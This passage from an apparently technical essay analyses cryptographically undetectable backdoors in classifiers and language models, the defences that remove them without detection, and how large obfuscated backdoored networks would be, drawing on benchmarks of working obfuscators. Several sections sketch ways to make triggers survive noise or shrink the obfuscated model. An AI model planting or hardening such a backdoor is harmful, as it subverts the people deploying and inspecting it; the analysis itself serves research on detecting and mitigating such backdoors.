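The language-model version loses non-replicability. A prompt has no leading digits to sign or trailing digits to hold the signature, and changing words to make room for a signature also changes the text that the signature covers. Kalavasis and colleagues leave even the definition of non-replicability for language models as an open question. Without a signature, anyone who knows the code and sees one triggered prompt can read s\* from it and use it in any other prompt. With the typo code, comparing the altered prompt with the original is enough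 to recover s\*. A defender who finds a triggered prompt in the logs can do the same and use s\* to study the malicious model.

The construction also covers only models with a fixed context window, because a circuit accepts inputs of one length. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. The theorem's guarantee concerns the triggered prompt itself, so for f̂ to keep controlling a long answer, the decoder must ignore the tokens the model has added and the trigger must stay in the context window. An attacker could probably arrange both, but the definition of a steganographic function does not ensure it. Kalavasis and colleagues implemented neither version of their backdoor.

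### Noise and rewriting

Kalavasis and colleagues name a simple defence against each version. A bank can add a little random noise to every number in a record before classifying it. The backdoor's check needs the right seed and a valid signature, which together take up 256 bits in the earlier example. If the noise flips each of those bits with a probability of 1%, the whole trigger survives about 8% of the time, and if it scrambles them completely, the trigger practically never survives. Rounding every number to its leading digits removes the trigger, and the bank can measure how much accuracy this loses on its own test records. For a language model, the defender can have a second model correct the spelling of each prompt, which erases a message written in typos.

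They reply that modified attacks could get past these fixes, as has happened many times with backdoors in cryptography, and that their contribution is to show that such vulnerabilities exist. They do not describe a modified attack, but one that withstands noise would be simple. The supplier would encode the seed with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the seed can be recovered from a damaged copy, and build the decoder into the circuit. The proof of undetectability still holds, because it does not depend on how the circuit reads the seed from the input.

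The altered digits must then be large enough to be recoverable despite the noise. Shannon's formula for noisy channels gives an estimate of the size needed. Under this formula, n numbers can carry at most (n/2)·log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the average squared size of the alteration divided by that of the noise. To fit 256 bits into a loan record with 100 numbers, the alterations must be about six times as large as the noise. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so with an ideal code, alterations a twentieth the size of the noise would be enough. Adding noise is therefore a reasonable defence for the bank but a poor one for an image classifier.

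A more elaborate defence, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. It has proven guarantees against ordinary adversarial examples, but it relies on the model being right at most points near the input, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers throughout a small region around an input of its choice. This barely changes the model's measured accuracy, because almost no ordinary data falls in that region.

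Rewriting a prompt removes typos and can change the choice of synonyms, but it has to preserve the facts. A prompt that names ten towns in a fixed order, chosen from a list of ten thousand, carries about 133 bits, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the names and probably the order. Such a trigger changes what the prompt is about, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who writes the whole prompt. The defender also needs a rewriting model that doesn't come from the suspect supplier, and rewriting is harmful where exact wording matters, as in program code or a contract. It is still worth doing because it forces the attacker to use a code that survives paraphrase.

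### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Neither defence requires anyone to know whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of removing backdoors without detecting them. They borrow Or Zamir's comparison with handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) also study the distinction between detecting an attack and mitigating it in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*.

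The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without any need to find the inputs on which P fails.

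A mitigator, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define it, can query the suspect model and draw fresh labelled examples. Whatever the supplier did, the mitigator must produce essentially the same predictions as a clean model that the defender would have accepted. It must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one. The suspect model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. Security depends only on an assumption about the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the supplier does not control.

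They construct mitigators for three kinds of relationship between inputs and labels. In the simplest, the true label is close to a linear function of n numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To predict the label of an input x\*, the mitigator picks two random points on a straight line through x\*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x\*. It repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own is a uniformly random input, so the model's output there is almost always accurate. The mitigator never queries the model at x\*, so a trigger in x\* never reaches the model.

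The hard part is choosing the second point so that it too is uniformly random. Picking a random point on the line does not work, because in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge. In an n-dimensional ball, a uniformly random point falls within half the radius of the centre with probability only 2<sup>−n</sup>. Both points therefore tend to be far from x\* and close to each other, and extending the line to x\* magnifies small errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ, the mitigator needs a suspect model that is within δ/20n on most inputs. When n is 100, the model's error on those inputs must be 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the prediction. However, the number of queries does not grow with n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples.

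For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries the model at d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. The magnification of errors then grows like (Cnd²)<sup>d</sup>, where C is a constant. A more refined mitigator for linear functions compares the model's answers with fresh labelled examples. This reduces the magnification to about n<sup>0.9</sup> and prevents the supplier from pushing the average prediction for a chosen input up or down, but it requires assuming that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

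The remaining class consists of functions of n inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are an example. If the suspect model is close enough to a τ-heavy function, the supplier can shift each weight by at most τ/3. Parities in the true function therefore keep a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others stay at or below τ/3. A known algorithm finds every parity with a weight above τ/2 by querying the model, so it returns the same list whatever the supplier did. The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh examples. Unlike the other two mitigators, this one outputs a complete clean model.

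For decision trees of depth log₂ n, this takes polynomial time, while the best known general method of learning from random examples takes roughly n<sup>log n</sup> steps. But the theorem's "close enough" condition is severe. With 100 input variables, the suspect model can be wrong on at most one input in 360,000, and the true labels must be just as close to a τ-heavy function.

Obfuscation does not protect the supplier's backdoor here, because these mitigators only query the model. They work as well on a network obfuscated with iO as on an ordinary one, and they would work unchanged against the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues. Their limits come from the tasks they cover. Loan applications are not spread evenly over a convex region, and if creditworthiness were close to a linear function of 100 numbers, the bank could fit that function itself from a few hundred or a few thousand past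 records. None of the three classes resembles the task of continuing a text.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that these restrictions are partly unavoidable. A mitigator that worked for every distribution of inputs could not be substantially more efficient than learning from random examples. By an argument that goes back to Feldman (2009), a learner can draw a large enough sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and answer all the mitigator's queries from it. Even with evenly distributed inputs, if the true labels have no pattern, a query reveals only one label, as a random example does. They cite a similar result by Christiano and colleagues for defenders who can read the weights, whose proof uses iO to keep the weights from helping the defender.

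Methods aimed at real language models require more information. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors by editing the weights, and assumes that the defender knows the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Its experiments cover a few synthetic data-poisoning attacks, none designed to evade this kind of removal. For the language-model backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, an inspector who has only the model cannot efficiently identify the trigger and rule, since finding the trigger would reveal the backdoor. A defender who catches a triggered prompt in use could identify them, and could then block every later prompt that carries the same seed without editing the weights.

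## What theorems say about the size of obfuscated programs

A defender needs noise, rewriting or a mitigator only if a supplier can build the obfuscated model. The computation this takes depends on the obfuscator. Kalavasis and colleagues assume only that iO obfuscates a circuit of M gates in time poly(M, λ), and they give neither an exponent nor a constant. That time includes writing the output, so the bound also limits the output's size.

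### What a polynomial bound leaves open

The notation poly(M, λ) stands for some fixed polynomial in M and λ. An obfuscator that turns M gates into 10·M·λ gates counts as efficient, and so does one that turns them into M²·λ⁵ gates. The backdoor theorem holds for both. With λ = 128 and a circuit of a billion gates, which is modest for a neural network, the first obfuscator produces about 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> gates and the second about 3.4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. A machine that evaluates 10<sup>18</sup> gates a second would run the smaller program in about a microsecond, but it would need about a thousand years to get one answer from the larger one.

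Cryptographers accept such a loose notion of efficiency because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a proof can chain several steps without tracking how much each one enlarges the program. The backdoor construction converts a network to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back to a network. The exponents of these three steps multiply. If the circuit for a network of size s had s² gates and the obfuscator squared that number, the result would grow like s⁴.

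A polynomial bound is also only an upper limit, so any reason to think the backdoored model must be large has to come from the obfuscators that cryptographers know how to build.

### Doing slightly better than a table

The simplest obfuscator publishes a circuit's truth table, the complete list of its outputs. This hides the original circuit even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. The truth table of a circuit with n input bits and m output bits has 2<sup>n</sup> rows of m bits. For a program with 20 input bits, that is about a million rows, which is practical, but useful programs read more input than that.

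The lecture notes *IO Construction* explain a surprising fact about this baseline, which is that beating it slightly is almost as good as beating it completely. Suppose an obfuscator produces programs of size

$$\mathrm{poly}(\lambda,|C|)\cdot 2^{(1-\alpha)n}$$

for some constant α above zero. With α = 0.1 and n = 40, it replaces a table of about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> rows with something 16 times smaller, before counting the polynomial factor. That is still exponential in n. Yet if one-way functions exist, and if both they and the weak obfuscator are secure enough, cryptographers can turn it into a true iO with polynomial size.

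They do this with a tree that has one level for each input bit. The user receives the program at the root, gives it the first bit of the input, and gets back a new obfuscated program that handles only inputs beginning with that bit. The new program takes the second bit and returns another program, and so on. After all n bits, the user holds a program with the whole input x built in, and running it gives C(x).

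Each program in the tree prints its successor one bit at a time. Its input is therefore short, consisting of the next bit of x and a position in the successor's code, and its truth table has only two rows for each bit of the successor. The weak obfuscator shrinks that table a little. If S<sub>i</sub> is the size of the obfuscated program at level i, then

$$S_i\le c\cdot(2\,S_{i+1})^{1-\alpha},\qquad c=\mathrm{poly}(\lambda,|C|).$$

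If α were 0, the size would at least double at every level, so n levels would again multiply it by at least 2<sup>n</sup>. For any α above zero, the size stops growing at about (2c)<sup>1/α</sup>, however deep the tree is.

That exponent can make a polynomial bound enormous. If c grows like |C|² and α is 0.1, the bound grows like |C|<sup>20</sup>, which for a billion gates is 10<sup>180</sup>. The argument proves that efficient iO follows from the weak kind, but nobody could run the program it describes.

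### The four assumptions behind iO

Most earlier proposals for iO relied on assumptions that their inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that rests only on problems with a long history of study. They assume that four things are hard:

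- Learning With Errors, which asks an attacker to tell many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small error, from random data.
- Learning Parity with Noise over large prime fields, a similar problem in which most equations are exact and a small fraction, 1/ℓ<sup>δ</sup> for ℓ secret numbers, are completely wrong.
- Breaking a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n<sup>1+τ</sup> bits, for some τ above zero, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
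- The Decision Linear problem, which concerns certain algebraic groups in which one can multiply two hidden numbers together.

In an abstract with the same title, Lin (2021) reported a version that needs only three assumptions.

Jain, Lin and Sahai use them to build functional encryption (FE), in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The algebraic groups let an FE scheme evaluate polynomials of degree two in hidden values, because a user can multiply two hidden numbers but not three. FE for all circuits also needs a pseudorandom generator that the scheme can evaluate within this limit, and ordinary generators have a higher degree. They therefore split the seed into a public and a private part and make the generator's output a degree-two function of the private part.

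To do so, they publish the seed σ disguised as b = sA + e + σ, where A is a public random matrix, s is secret and e is mostly zero. Subtracting sA from b gives σ with a few wrong entries. The generator's output on this damaged seed is a polynomial of some higher degree d in b and s. They compute in advance every product of up to d/2 (rounded up) entries of s and store these products in the private seed, which lowers the degree to two. Few output bits are wrong, because few seed entries are wrong and each output bit depends on only a few of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai sort the output bits at random into buckets, write the corrections for each bucket as a square matrix that is almost entirely zero, and store that matrix as a product of two thin matrices. Multiplying the thin matrices is also a degree-two computation.

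The generator is useful only if its seed is shorter than its output. The theorem ensures this by making the dimensions "large enough polynomials" in λ. Jain, Lin and Sahai give no numbers, but their formulas permit a rough check. For m output bits, the thin matrices contain about 2λ³m/ℓ<sup>δ/2</sup> numbers, which is fewer than m only if ℓ<sup>δ/2</sup> exceeds 2λ³. With λ = 128 and δ close to 1, the most favourable case, ℓ must exceed 2<sup>44</sup>, or about 18 trillion. The seed also stores the products of pairs of entries of s, so m must exceed roughly ℓ²/2. The generator would therefore need more than 10<sup>26</sup> output bits before its output was longer than its seed. The theorem's wording allows sizes this large, but an engineer would do better, because the factors of λ include slack that keeps the proof simple.

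### One encryption for every input bit

Polynomial hardness of the four problems is enough for FE. Jain, Lin and Sahai need a stronger assumption, subexponential hardness, to get from FE to iO. It means that an efficient attacker's advantage is at most 2<sup>−λ^ε</sup> for some constant ε above zero.

In the usual version of this step, the obfuscated program consists of one ciphertext and a series of FE keys, about one for each of the n input bits. The ciphertext encrypts the circuit C and an empty string. Applying the first key produces two ciphertexts, one encrypting C and the string 0, the other encrypting C and the string 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of the input x and applies the next key, which extends the string by another bit. After n rounds the user has an encryption of C and all of x, and the last key reveals C(x).

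Every round therefore performs an encryption inside a decryption. The function in each key includes the next round's whole encryption algorithm, written as a circuit, and the user evaluates every gate of that circuit under FE. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encrypting takes a million gates and that evaluating one gate under FE takes ten thousand operations. One round takes ten billion operations, and 256 rounds take about 2.6 trillion, before the last key starts to evaluate C. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) call this re-encryption a major source of inefficiency and replace it with matrix products.

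The sizes of the rounds add rather than multiply only if encrypting takes less time than the functions that the keys compute. If encrypting took twice as long as the function it prepared for, each round would have to be twice as large as the next, and 256 rounds would multiply the size by about 2<sup>256</sup>. This is the same problem as with truth tables, and the same small saving, a power of 1 − α, prevents it.

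### Why longer inputs need a larger λ

The security proof also adds to the size of the obfuscated program. It has to show that nobody can distinguish the obfuscations of two circuits, C₀ and C₁, that compute the same function. The standard method uses a hybrid program that behaves like C₁ on all inputs below some number i and like C₀ on the rest, and shows that raising i by one makes no noticeable difference. Going from C₀ to C₁ takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, one for each n-bit input. If an attacker's advantage at each step is at most η, the proof bounds the total advantage only by 2<sup>n</sup>·η, which is useless unless η is far below 2<sup>−n</sup>.

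Subexponential hardness makes this possible but requires a larger λ. With η = 2<sup>−λ^ε</sup>, λ<sup>ε</sup> must exceed n. If ε is one half, a 256-bit record requires λ to exceed 65,536, whereas cryptographers normally choose 128. If the obfuscator's size grew like λ⁵, that change alone would multiply the size by 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion. The tree construction in *IO Construction* has an even larger security loss because its proof repeats the argument at every level. The total loss is 2<sup>n</sup>·2<sup>n−1</sup>⋯2, which is 2<sup>32,896</sup> for n = 256, and *IO Construction* recommends a λ well above n².

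Neural networks read long inputs, so even the single loss of 2<sup>n</sup> requires a very large λ. With ε = 1/2, a loan record of 100 numbers at 30 bits each has 3,000 bits and requires λ above nine million. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 17,000 bits and requires λ above 289 million. Kalavasis and colleagues write each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, which would raise n to a hundred million, though a supplier could avoid this by feeding in token numbers and expanding them inside the circuit. The backdoor theorem still holds, because a circuit that uses all its inputs has at least about n gates, so poly(M, λ) already covers any polynomial in n.

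Many cryptographers suspect that the dependence on n is unavoidable, and they call it the input-length barrier. The informal argument concerns the reduction, the part of a security proof that turns any successful attack on the obfuscator into a solution of a hard problem. If C₀ and C₁ differ on even one input, an attacker can tell their obfuscated programs apart by running both on that input. A reduction that worked for such a pair would solve the hard problem without a real attack. The reduction must therefore depend on the two circuits being equal, and the only general way to be sure of that seems to be to check every input. In their slides for *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence* (2025), Shi, Ma and Dai label this argument "Not a formal proof" and list proving or disproving the barrier as an open question.

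### Twice the size, plus a remainder

Within these limits, theorists have made the leading term of the size very small. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan reached a bound of

$$2|C|+\mathrm{poly}(\lambda,d,n)$$

for circuits of depth d, where the depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Ananth, Jain and Sahai (2017) proved a similar bound for Turing machines, which are programs that can loop and can therefore be much shorter than the equivalent circuit. A machine M that reads at most L input bits becomes a program of size 2|M| + poly(λ, L). Earlier constructions had multiplied the size of M by at least λ.

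Ananth and colleagues get this result by encrypting M with ordinary cryptographic tools and obfuscating only a small program that encodes inputs. To compute M(x), the user runs the small program on x and combines the result with the encrypted M. The obfuscator does not process M, so its large overhead depends only on λ and L. The factor of two arises because the encrypted part has room for two machines, which lets the proof change one while the program runs the other. The construction assumes iO for circuits with subexponential security, along with an encryption scheme that lets anyone refresh a ciphertext without knowing its content. One call to the obfuscator can serve many machines, at a total size of twice their combined length plus a single poly(λ, L).

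The backdoored network is not small, even though the size blowup in the formula tends to two as the model grows. There are two reasons for this. One is that the remainder contains an entire obfuscated program, with all the overhead described in the previous sections. If the remainder came to 10<sup>30</sup> bits, it would be far larger than twice the size of any model that anyone could train.

The other reason is an inference from what these bounds measure, which is the length of the obfuscated program's description. Running the program takes much longer than reading it, because the user works on encrypted data throughout. The backdoor construction has to deliver a neural network, so the supplier must write out the whole computation as neurons, and the network's size depends on the running time rather than the description length. A bound of 2|M| would therefore help only a supplier who could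 ship a program instead of weights.

### Proofs of equality instead of lists of inputs

Jain and Jin (2022) avoided the input-length barrier for many pairs of programs. Checking all inputs may be the only general way to know that two circuits are equal, but a short proof of equality should make it unnecessary. For example, the two circuits for the toy loan rule are (a AND a) AND (b OR c) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c). One can compare them on all eight inputs, or prove them equal by simplifying "a AND a" to a and multiplying out the bracket. The proof stays two lines long even if b and c stand for large subcircuits with thousands of inputs.

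Jain and Jin require a proof that the two programs always give the same output, written in Cook's theory PV, a formal system for reasoning about polynomial-time programs. Such a proof yields, for each input length, a short proof in propositional logic that the programs agree on inputs of that length. Under this condition, they made the size of the obfuscated program independent of the input length, assuming subexponentially secure iO for circuits and some standard cryptography. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some equal programs have no PV proof of equality, so the guarantee does not cover them.

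Shi and colleagues show how a proof can replace the list of inputs. Their obfuscator pads a circuit C₁ with idle gates, leaving space for a second circuit C₂ and a proof that the two always agree. The security argument fills this space a few gates at a time, first with C₂ and then with the lines of the proof, each written as a tiny circuit that checks one step. Every line of a valid proof is true, so requiring all the checks to pass doesn't change the output. Once the proof is in place, the argument can switch the output from C₁ to C₂ and then clear the space again. Each version differs from the next only in a tiny subcircuit, so the obfuscator needs to hide only tiny changes, and the number of versions grows with the length of the proof rather than with 2<sup>n</sup>.

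The obfuscated program has size Õ<sub>λ</sub>(N<sub>circ</sub> + N<sub>proof</sub>), where N<sub>circ</sub> is the size of the circuit and N<sub>proof</sub> is the length of the proof. The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and the subscript hides factors that depend on λ. Unlike the bounds with a leading factor of two, this one also covers the program's running time, so it would carry over to a network. The bound assumes subexponentially secure one-way functions, fully homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on encrypted data), and an iO for very small circuits.

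The factor hidden in the subscript may still be enormous. The scheme replaces each gate with an obfuscated version of a small program, which checks that its two encrypted inputs are genuine and come from the same run, decrypts them, computes the gate, and encrypts the result. With their authentication tags, these inputs run to hundreds or thousands of bits. Obfuscating the small programs requires an ordinary iO, whose λ would presumably have to grow with the input length. If so, the same barrier applies to every gate, though the size of each obfuscated program does not depend on the model.

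Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that an obfuscated program can be smaller than the original if part of the program is public. The size of their obfuscator's output depends only on the secret part and on the size of a program that generates a proof that two programs are equal. For pairs with a short proof, they need no stronger assumptions than Jain and Jin did. To cover all equal pairs, they need an additional tool, such as a very compact form of witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a given puzzle can read it. There are candidates for that tool, but nobody has yet built it from standard assumptions.

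This would keep a backdoor small only if the supplier published the model. The secret part would then be little more than the backdoor's check, and the obfuscated part would be small compared with the weights. But a supplier who publishes the weights has no obvious reason to attach an unreadable program, and if the weights stay secret, the secret part includes all of them.

The honest supplier must add idle gates to match the size of a backdoored circuit. Jain, Jin and colleagues show that in many applications of iO a public random string can replace such padding. A standard string used by every supplier would look less suspicious than idle gates, but nobody seems to have worked out this replacement for the backdoor.

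### Whether the backdoor has a short proof

The improvements based on proofs help Snoogle only if the backdoor argument compares circuits whose equality has a short proof. In the argument of Kalavasis and colleagues, the clean circuit C and the circuit C<sub>r</sub> with the dead check are equal only because no seed produces the random string r. A proof of equality must establish this, and the obvious one checks all 2<sup>λ₁</sup> seeds. Shi and colleagues use this kind of check, a comparison with a string outside the generator's range, as an example of equal programs without a short proof of equality.

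That is a belief about generators, and their security doesn't imply it. If a generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can recognise its outputs unaided. There could still be a short certificate that r lies outside the range, which anyone could check but nobody could find. Some generators may well have such certificates. Without one, the bounds of Jain and Jin and of Shi and colleagues do not cover the backdoor theorem as it stands. The bounds with a leading factor of two do cover it, since they hold for any two equal programs.

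A small change to the check would probably repair this. Shi and colleagues contrast the generator with a check based on public-key encryption, which does have a short proof. Encryption uses random bits, so a message has many possible ciphertexts. The supplier would put a public key and a ciphertext c into the circuit, and the check would pass if encrypting the message 0, with the trigger as the random bits, gives exactly c. In the imaginary model, c is an encryption of 1. No trigger can pass the check there, because c would then be an encryption of both 0 and 1, which is impossible if the scheme always decrypts correctly. This argument is the short proof. In the model that the supplier ships, c is an encryption of 0, and the trigger is the random bits that produced it. Nobody without the decryption key can tell which kind of ciphertext the circuit contains.

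The rest of the proof is easy. It doesn't need to analyze the signature check, because a condition that requires two things fails whenever either one does. The remaining gates are the same in both circuits, so the proof needs only about one line for each, and its length is roughly proportional to |C|. The supplier can also keep the trigger at 128 bits by stretching a short seed into the random bits for the encryption. Using public-key encryption requires a somewhat stronger assumption, since it is not known to follow from one-way functions, but Learning With Errors is enough to build it.

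Kalavasis and colleagues do not consider this variant, and the argument is an inference that still needs a full proof. If it holds, an obfuscated network with a backdoor could be larger than the original by little more than a factor that depends on λ. No published theorem gives that factor a value, and Shi and colleagues list "Concretely efficient iO" among their open questions. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed all the circuits for their signature scheme and estimated the resources those circuits need. The scheme needs obfuscation to be secure, but they judged that even the quasilinear construction would make the circuits too large, so they implemented the scheme without obfuscation.

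## What working obfuscators have measured

A few groups have built working obfuscators, and their measurements are the only direct evidence of how large the hidden constants are. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described the first. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, then benchmarked the original iO candidate of Garg and colleagues and found it "far away from being practical". In 2016 Lewi and colleagues built a more flexible framework, 5Gen. *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (Halevi, Halevi and colleagues, 2017) then reported obfuscating a program with far more internal states. Since 2025 Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has been writing code for a newer kind of obfuscator. The Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter gives a size and a time for it in *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*.

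None of these groups obfuscated a neural network. The table lists sizes and times from three of the projects, alongside the truth table that would do the same job for one output bit.

| Source | Program | Input bits | Obfuscated size | Time to obfuscate | Time per evaluation | Truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues, 2014 | point function | 8 | 1.75 GB | 17 minutes | 58 seconds | 32 bytes |
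| same | point function | 12 | 9.07 GB | 81 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 512 bytes |
| same | point function | 16 | 31.13 GB | 6.5 hours | 11 minutes | 8 KB |
| Halevi and colleagues, 2017 | read-once program with over 100 states | 80 | 9 TB | 23 days | under 25 minutes | 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> bytes |
| Zero Knowledge, on Machina iO, 2025 | small circuit | 4 | 50 GB | over 6 hours | – | 2 bytes |

### Fifteen AND gates in 31 gigabytes

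A point function returns 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others, so it is the password backdoor without the model. The 16-bit version needs only 15 AND gates.

Apon and colleagues first turn the function into a branching program, a machine that reads one input bit at each step and moves between a fixed set of states. For a single AND gate there are four states: start, halfway, accept and reject. If the first bit is 1, the machine moves from start to halfway, and if the second is also 1, it moves to accept. A 0 at either step sends it to reject. Each step becomes a pair of square matrices, one for each value of the bit, with a 1 in row i and column j if the machine can move from state i to state j. Ones on the diagonal let the machine stay in the same state. To run the program, the user picks the matrix that matches each input bit, multiplies the matrices, and reads the entry in the row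 for start and the column for accept. That entry is 1 exactly when both bits are 1.

The obfuscator then hides the matrices in two stages. It first multiplies each one by random invertible matrices that cancel between neighbours:

$$(R_0B_1R_1^{-1})(R_1B_2R_2^{-1})\cdots(R_{m-1}B_mR_m^{-1})=R_0\,(B_1B_2\cdots B_m)\,R_m^{-1}.$$

Two extra vectors at the ends remove R<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>m</sub>. The matrices give a sensible result only when the user multiplies them in the right order. In the second stage, the obfuscator encodes every entry with a multilinear map, which works like an encryption scheme that lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers a limited number of times and then test whether the final result is zero. Labels on the encodings stop the user from treating the same input bit as 0 in one step and as 1 in another.

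The encodings account for nearly all of the size. Apon and colleagues used the CLT13 map, designed by Coron and colleagues, in which each encoded number contains random noise that grows with every multiplication. Each encoding must be long enough to hold the noise built up by the last step. For the 16-bit function, the map uses 12,107 secret primes of 2,124 bits each, so one encoded number takes about 25.7 million bits, or 3.2 MB. The program consists of 16 pairs of 18-by-18 matrices, which have 10,368 entries in total, each a single 0 or 1 before encoding. Together, the encoded entries should take about 33 billion bytes, which agrees with the measured 31.13 GB if a gigabyte means 2<sup>30</sup> bytes.

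These runs used λ = 52, which Apon and colleagues chose as the smallest "reasonable" value to experiment with. The 16-bit function would take about 226 GB at the usual λ = 128, according to their formulas for the length and number of the primes.

The 2014 paper's table of results gives the times shown above for this function, 6.5 hours to obfuscate it and 11 minutes for one evaluation, but its closing discussion gives about 9 hours and 3.3 hours. The larger figures are probably left over from an earlier version of the code, before Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues pointed out a much faster way to evaluate. Their method multiplies a single row of numbers by each matrix in turn instead of multiplying whole matrices together.

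Bernstein and colleagues found this speed-up while answering a challenge from Apon and colleagues, who had published an obfuscated 14-bit point function, with λ = 60, and invited others to find the secret input. Bernstein and colleagues tried all 16,384 inputs on 22 machines in about 17.5 minutes, without needing to attack the encodings. Even for longer inputs, a point can be hidden in much less space. Apon and colleagues mention publishing a hash of it, which takes a few dozen bytes. They chose point functions because their general method couldn't handle anything more interesting in a reasonable time.

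### Eighty bits, and the attacks on multilinear maps

Halevi and colleagues report that 5Gen obfuscated an 80-bit point function using CLT13. With 80 input bits, nobody can try every input or write out the full truth table. By the 2014 formulas, obfuscating an 80-bit point function would need about 61 TB even at λ = 52, so reaching that size required better engineering.

Halevi and colleagues' program also reads 80 bits, as 20 symbols of four bits each, but it has over 100 states, compared with 18 for Apon and colleagues' program. That is enough to check whether the input contains any of about 100 given substrings. CLT13 encodes matrix entries one at a time, so its resource use grows with the square of the number of states. Halevi and colleagues used a different map, GGH15, which encodes a whole matrix at once. Its resource use grows roughly like (M + n)², where n is the number of states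 and M is a large number set by the security level, so adding states makes little difference until n becomes comparable to M. They estimate that GGH15 becomes more efficient than CLT13 at about 50 states.

The obfuscation took 400 GB of memory and 23 days. The program has 20 steps with 16 matrices each, or about 3.2 million entries if each matrix has 100 rows and 100 columns. Dividing 9 TB by that number gives about 2.8 MB for each 0 or 1, close to the 3.2 MB of 2014. The three years of work between the two runs made larger programs possible but hardly changed the storage needed per entry. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different maps and parameters.

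Halevi and colleagues got this far by leaving out the random factors that the full construction uses to force the user to give an input bit the same value at every step that reads it. Including them would have enlarged all the parameters by a factor of at least several hundred and made the code impossible to run even for very short inputs. Without them, the obfuscator is safe only for read-once programs, which read each input symbol in a single step.

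Every obfuscator described here that was built before 2018 depends on a multilinear map, and attacks on these maps kept appearing. Apon and colleagues set their parameters against the attacks known in 2014. One new attack would have required making a CLT13 parameter four times as long, but they argued that it did not apply because they published only one test value, where the full scheme publishes several. If it had applied, their formulas would have put the 16-bit function at about 41 GB instead of 31 GB. Cryptanalysts later broke CLT13 completely in its original use, key exchange between several parties, and extended the attack to some obfuscators. A longer parameter does not fix a break of that kind. The stated security level of 52 therefore accounts only for the attacks known in 2014, and the 31 GB function is probably less secure than that.

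GGH15 has resisted attacks somewhat better. Coron and colleagues broke a key exchange based on it, but their attack needs many encodings of the same matrices, which an obfuscated program does not provide. Chen and colleagues found a quantum attack on GGH15 obfuscation, relying on the random factors that Halevi and colleagues had left out. In 2017 Halevi and colleagues knew of no attack on their read-once version, though they called the security of all multilinear maps "poorly understood".

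### Four input bits in 50 gigabytes

The newer obfuscators rely on lattice problems related to Learning With Errors. Machina iO's code implements part of Diamond iO, a scheme by Suegami and colleagues that replaces repeated re-encryption with matrix products. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park announced the implementation in *Hello, World* in May 2025.

According to Zero Knowledge's newsletter, which summarises an interview with two members of the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit takes over six hours and 50 GB. The figure is second-hand, but it fits what Sora and Enrico wrote in *MachinaIO*, the team's June 2025 project plan, that their code could support "only a few input bits". If "4-bit" refers to the input, the circuit's truth table has 16 rows. With one output bit, the table fits in two bytes, and the obfuscated program is about 25 billion times larger. Even if every row held a 128-bit key,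 the table would take only 256 bytes.

The 50 GB figure comes from code that did not implement full iO. Suegami (2025) described the gaps that June in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*. The code encrypted a key built into the program, but not the program itself. It implemented a weaker notion that covers only programs with random-looking outputs, and it omitted the hashing step that turns this notion into iO for all circuits. The team had also found that its first design for the internal pseudorandom function could not be proven secure, and Suegami warned that the parameters might be too optimistic. Only the step that feeds the user's input bits into the encrypted computation followed the theory exactly, so the run mainly measures that step. The missing parts would add overhead.

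Some of the parameters are also smaller than the security proof requires, because they do not compensate for its usual security loss of about 2<sup>L</sup> for L input bits. Sora and Enrico decided to ignore this loss until they build a production system, arguing that smaller parameters do not by themselves enable an attack. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the theorem does not cover the measured sizes.

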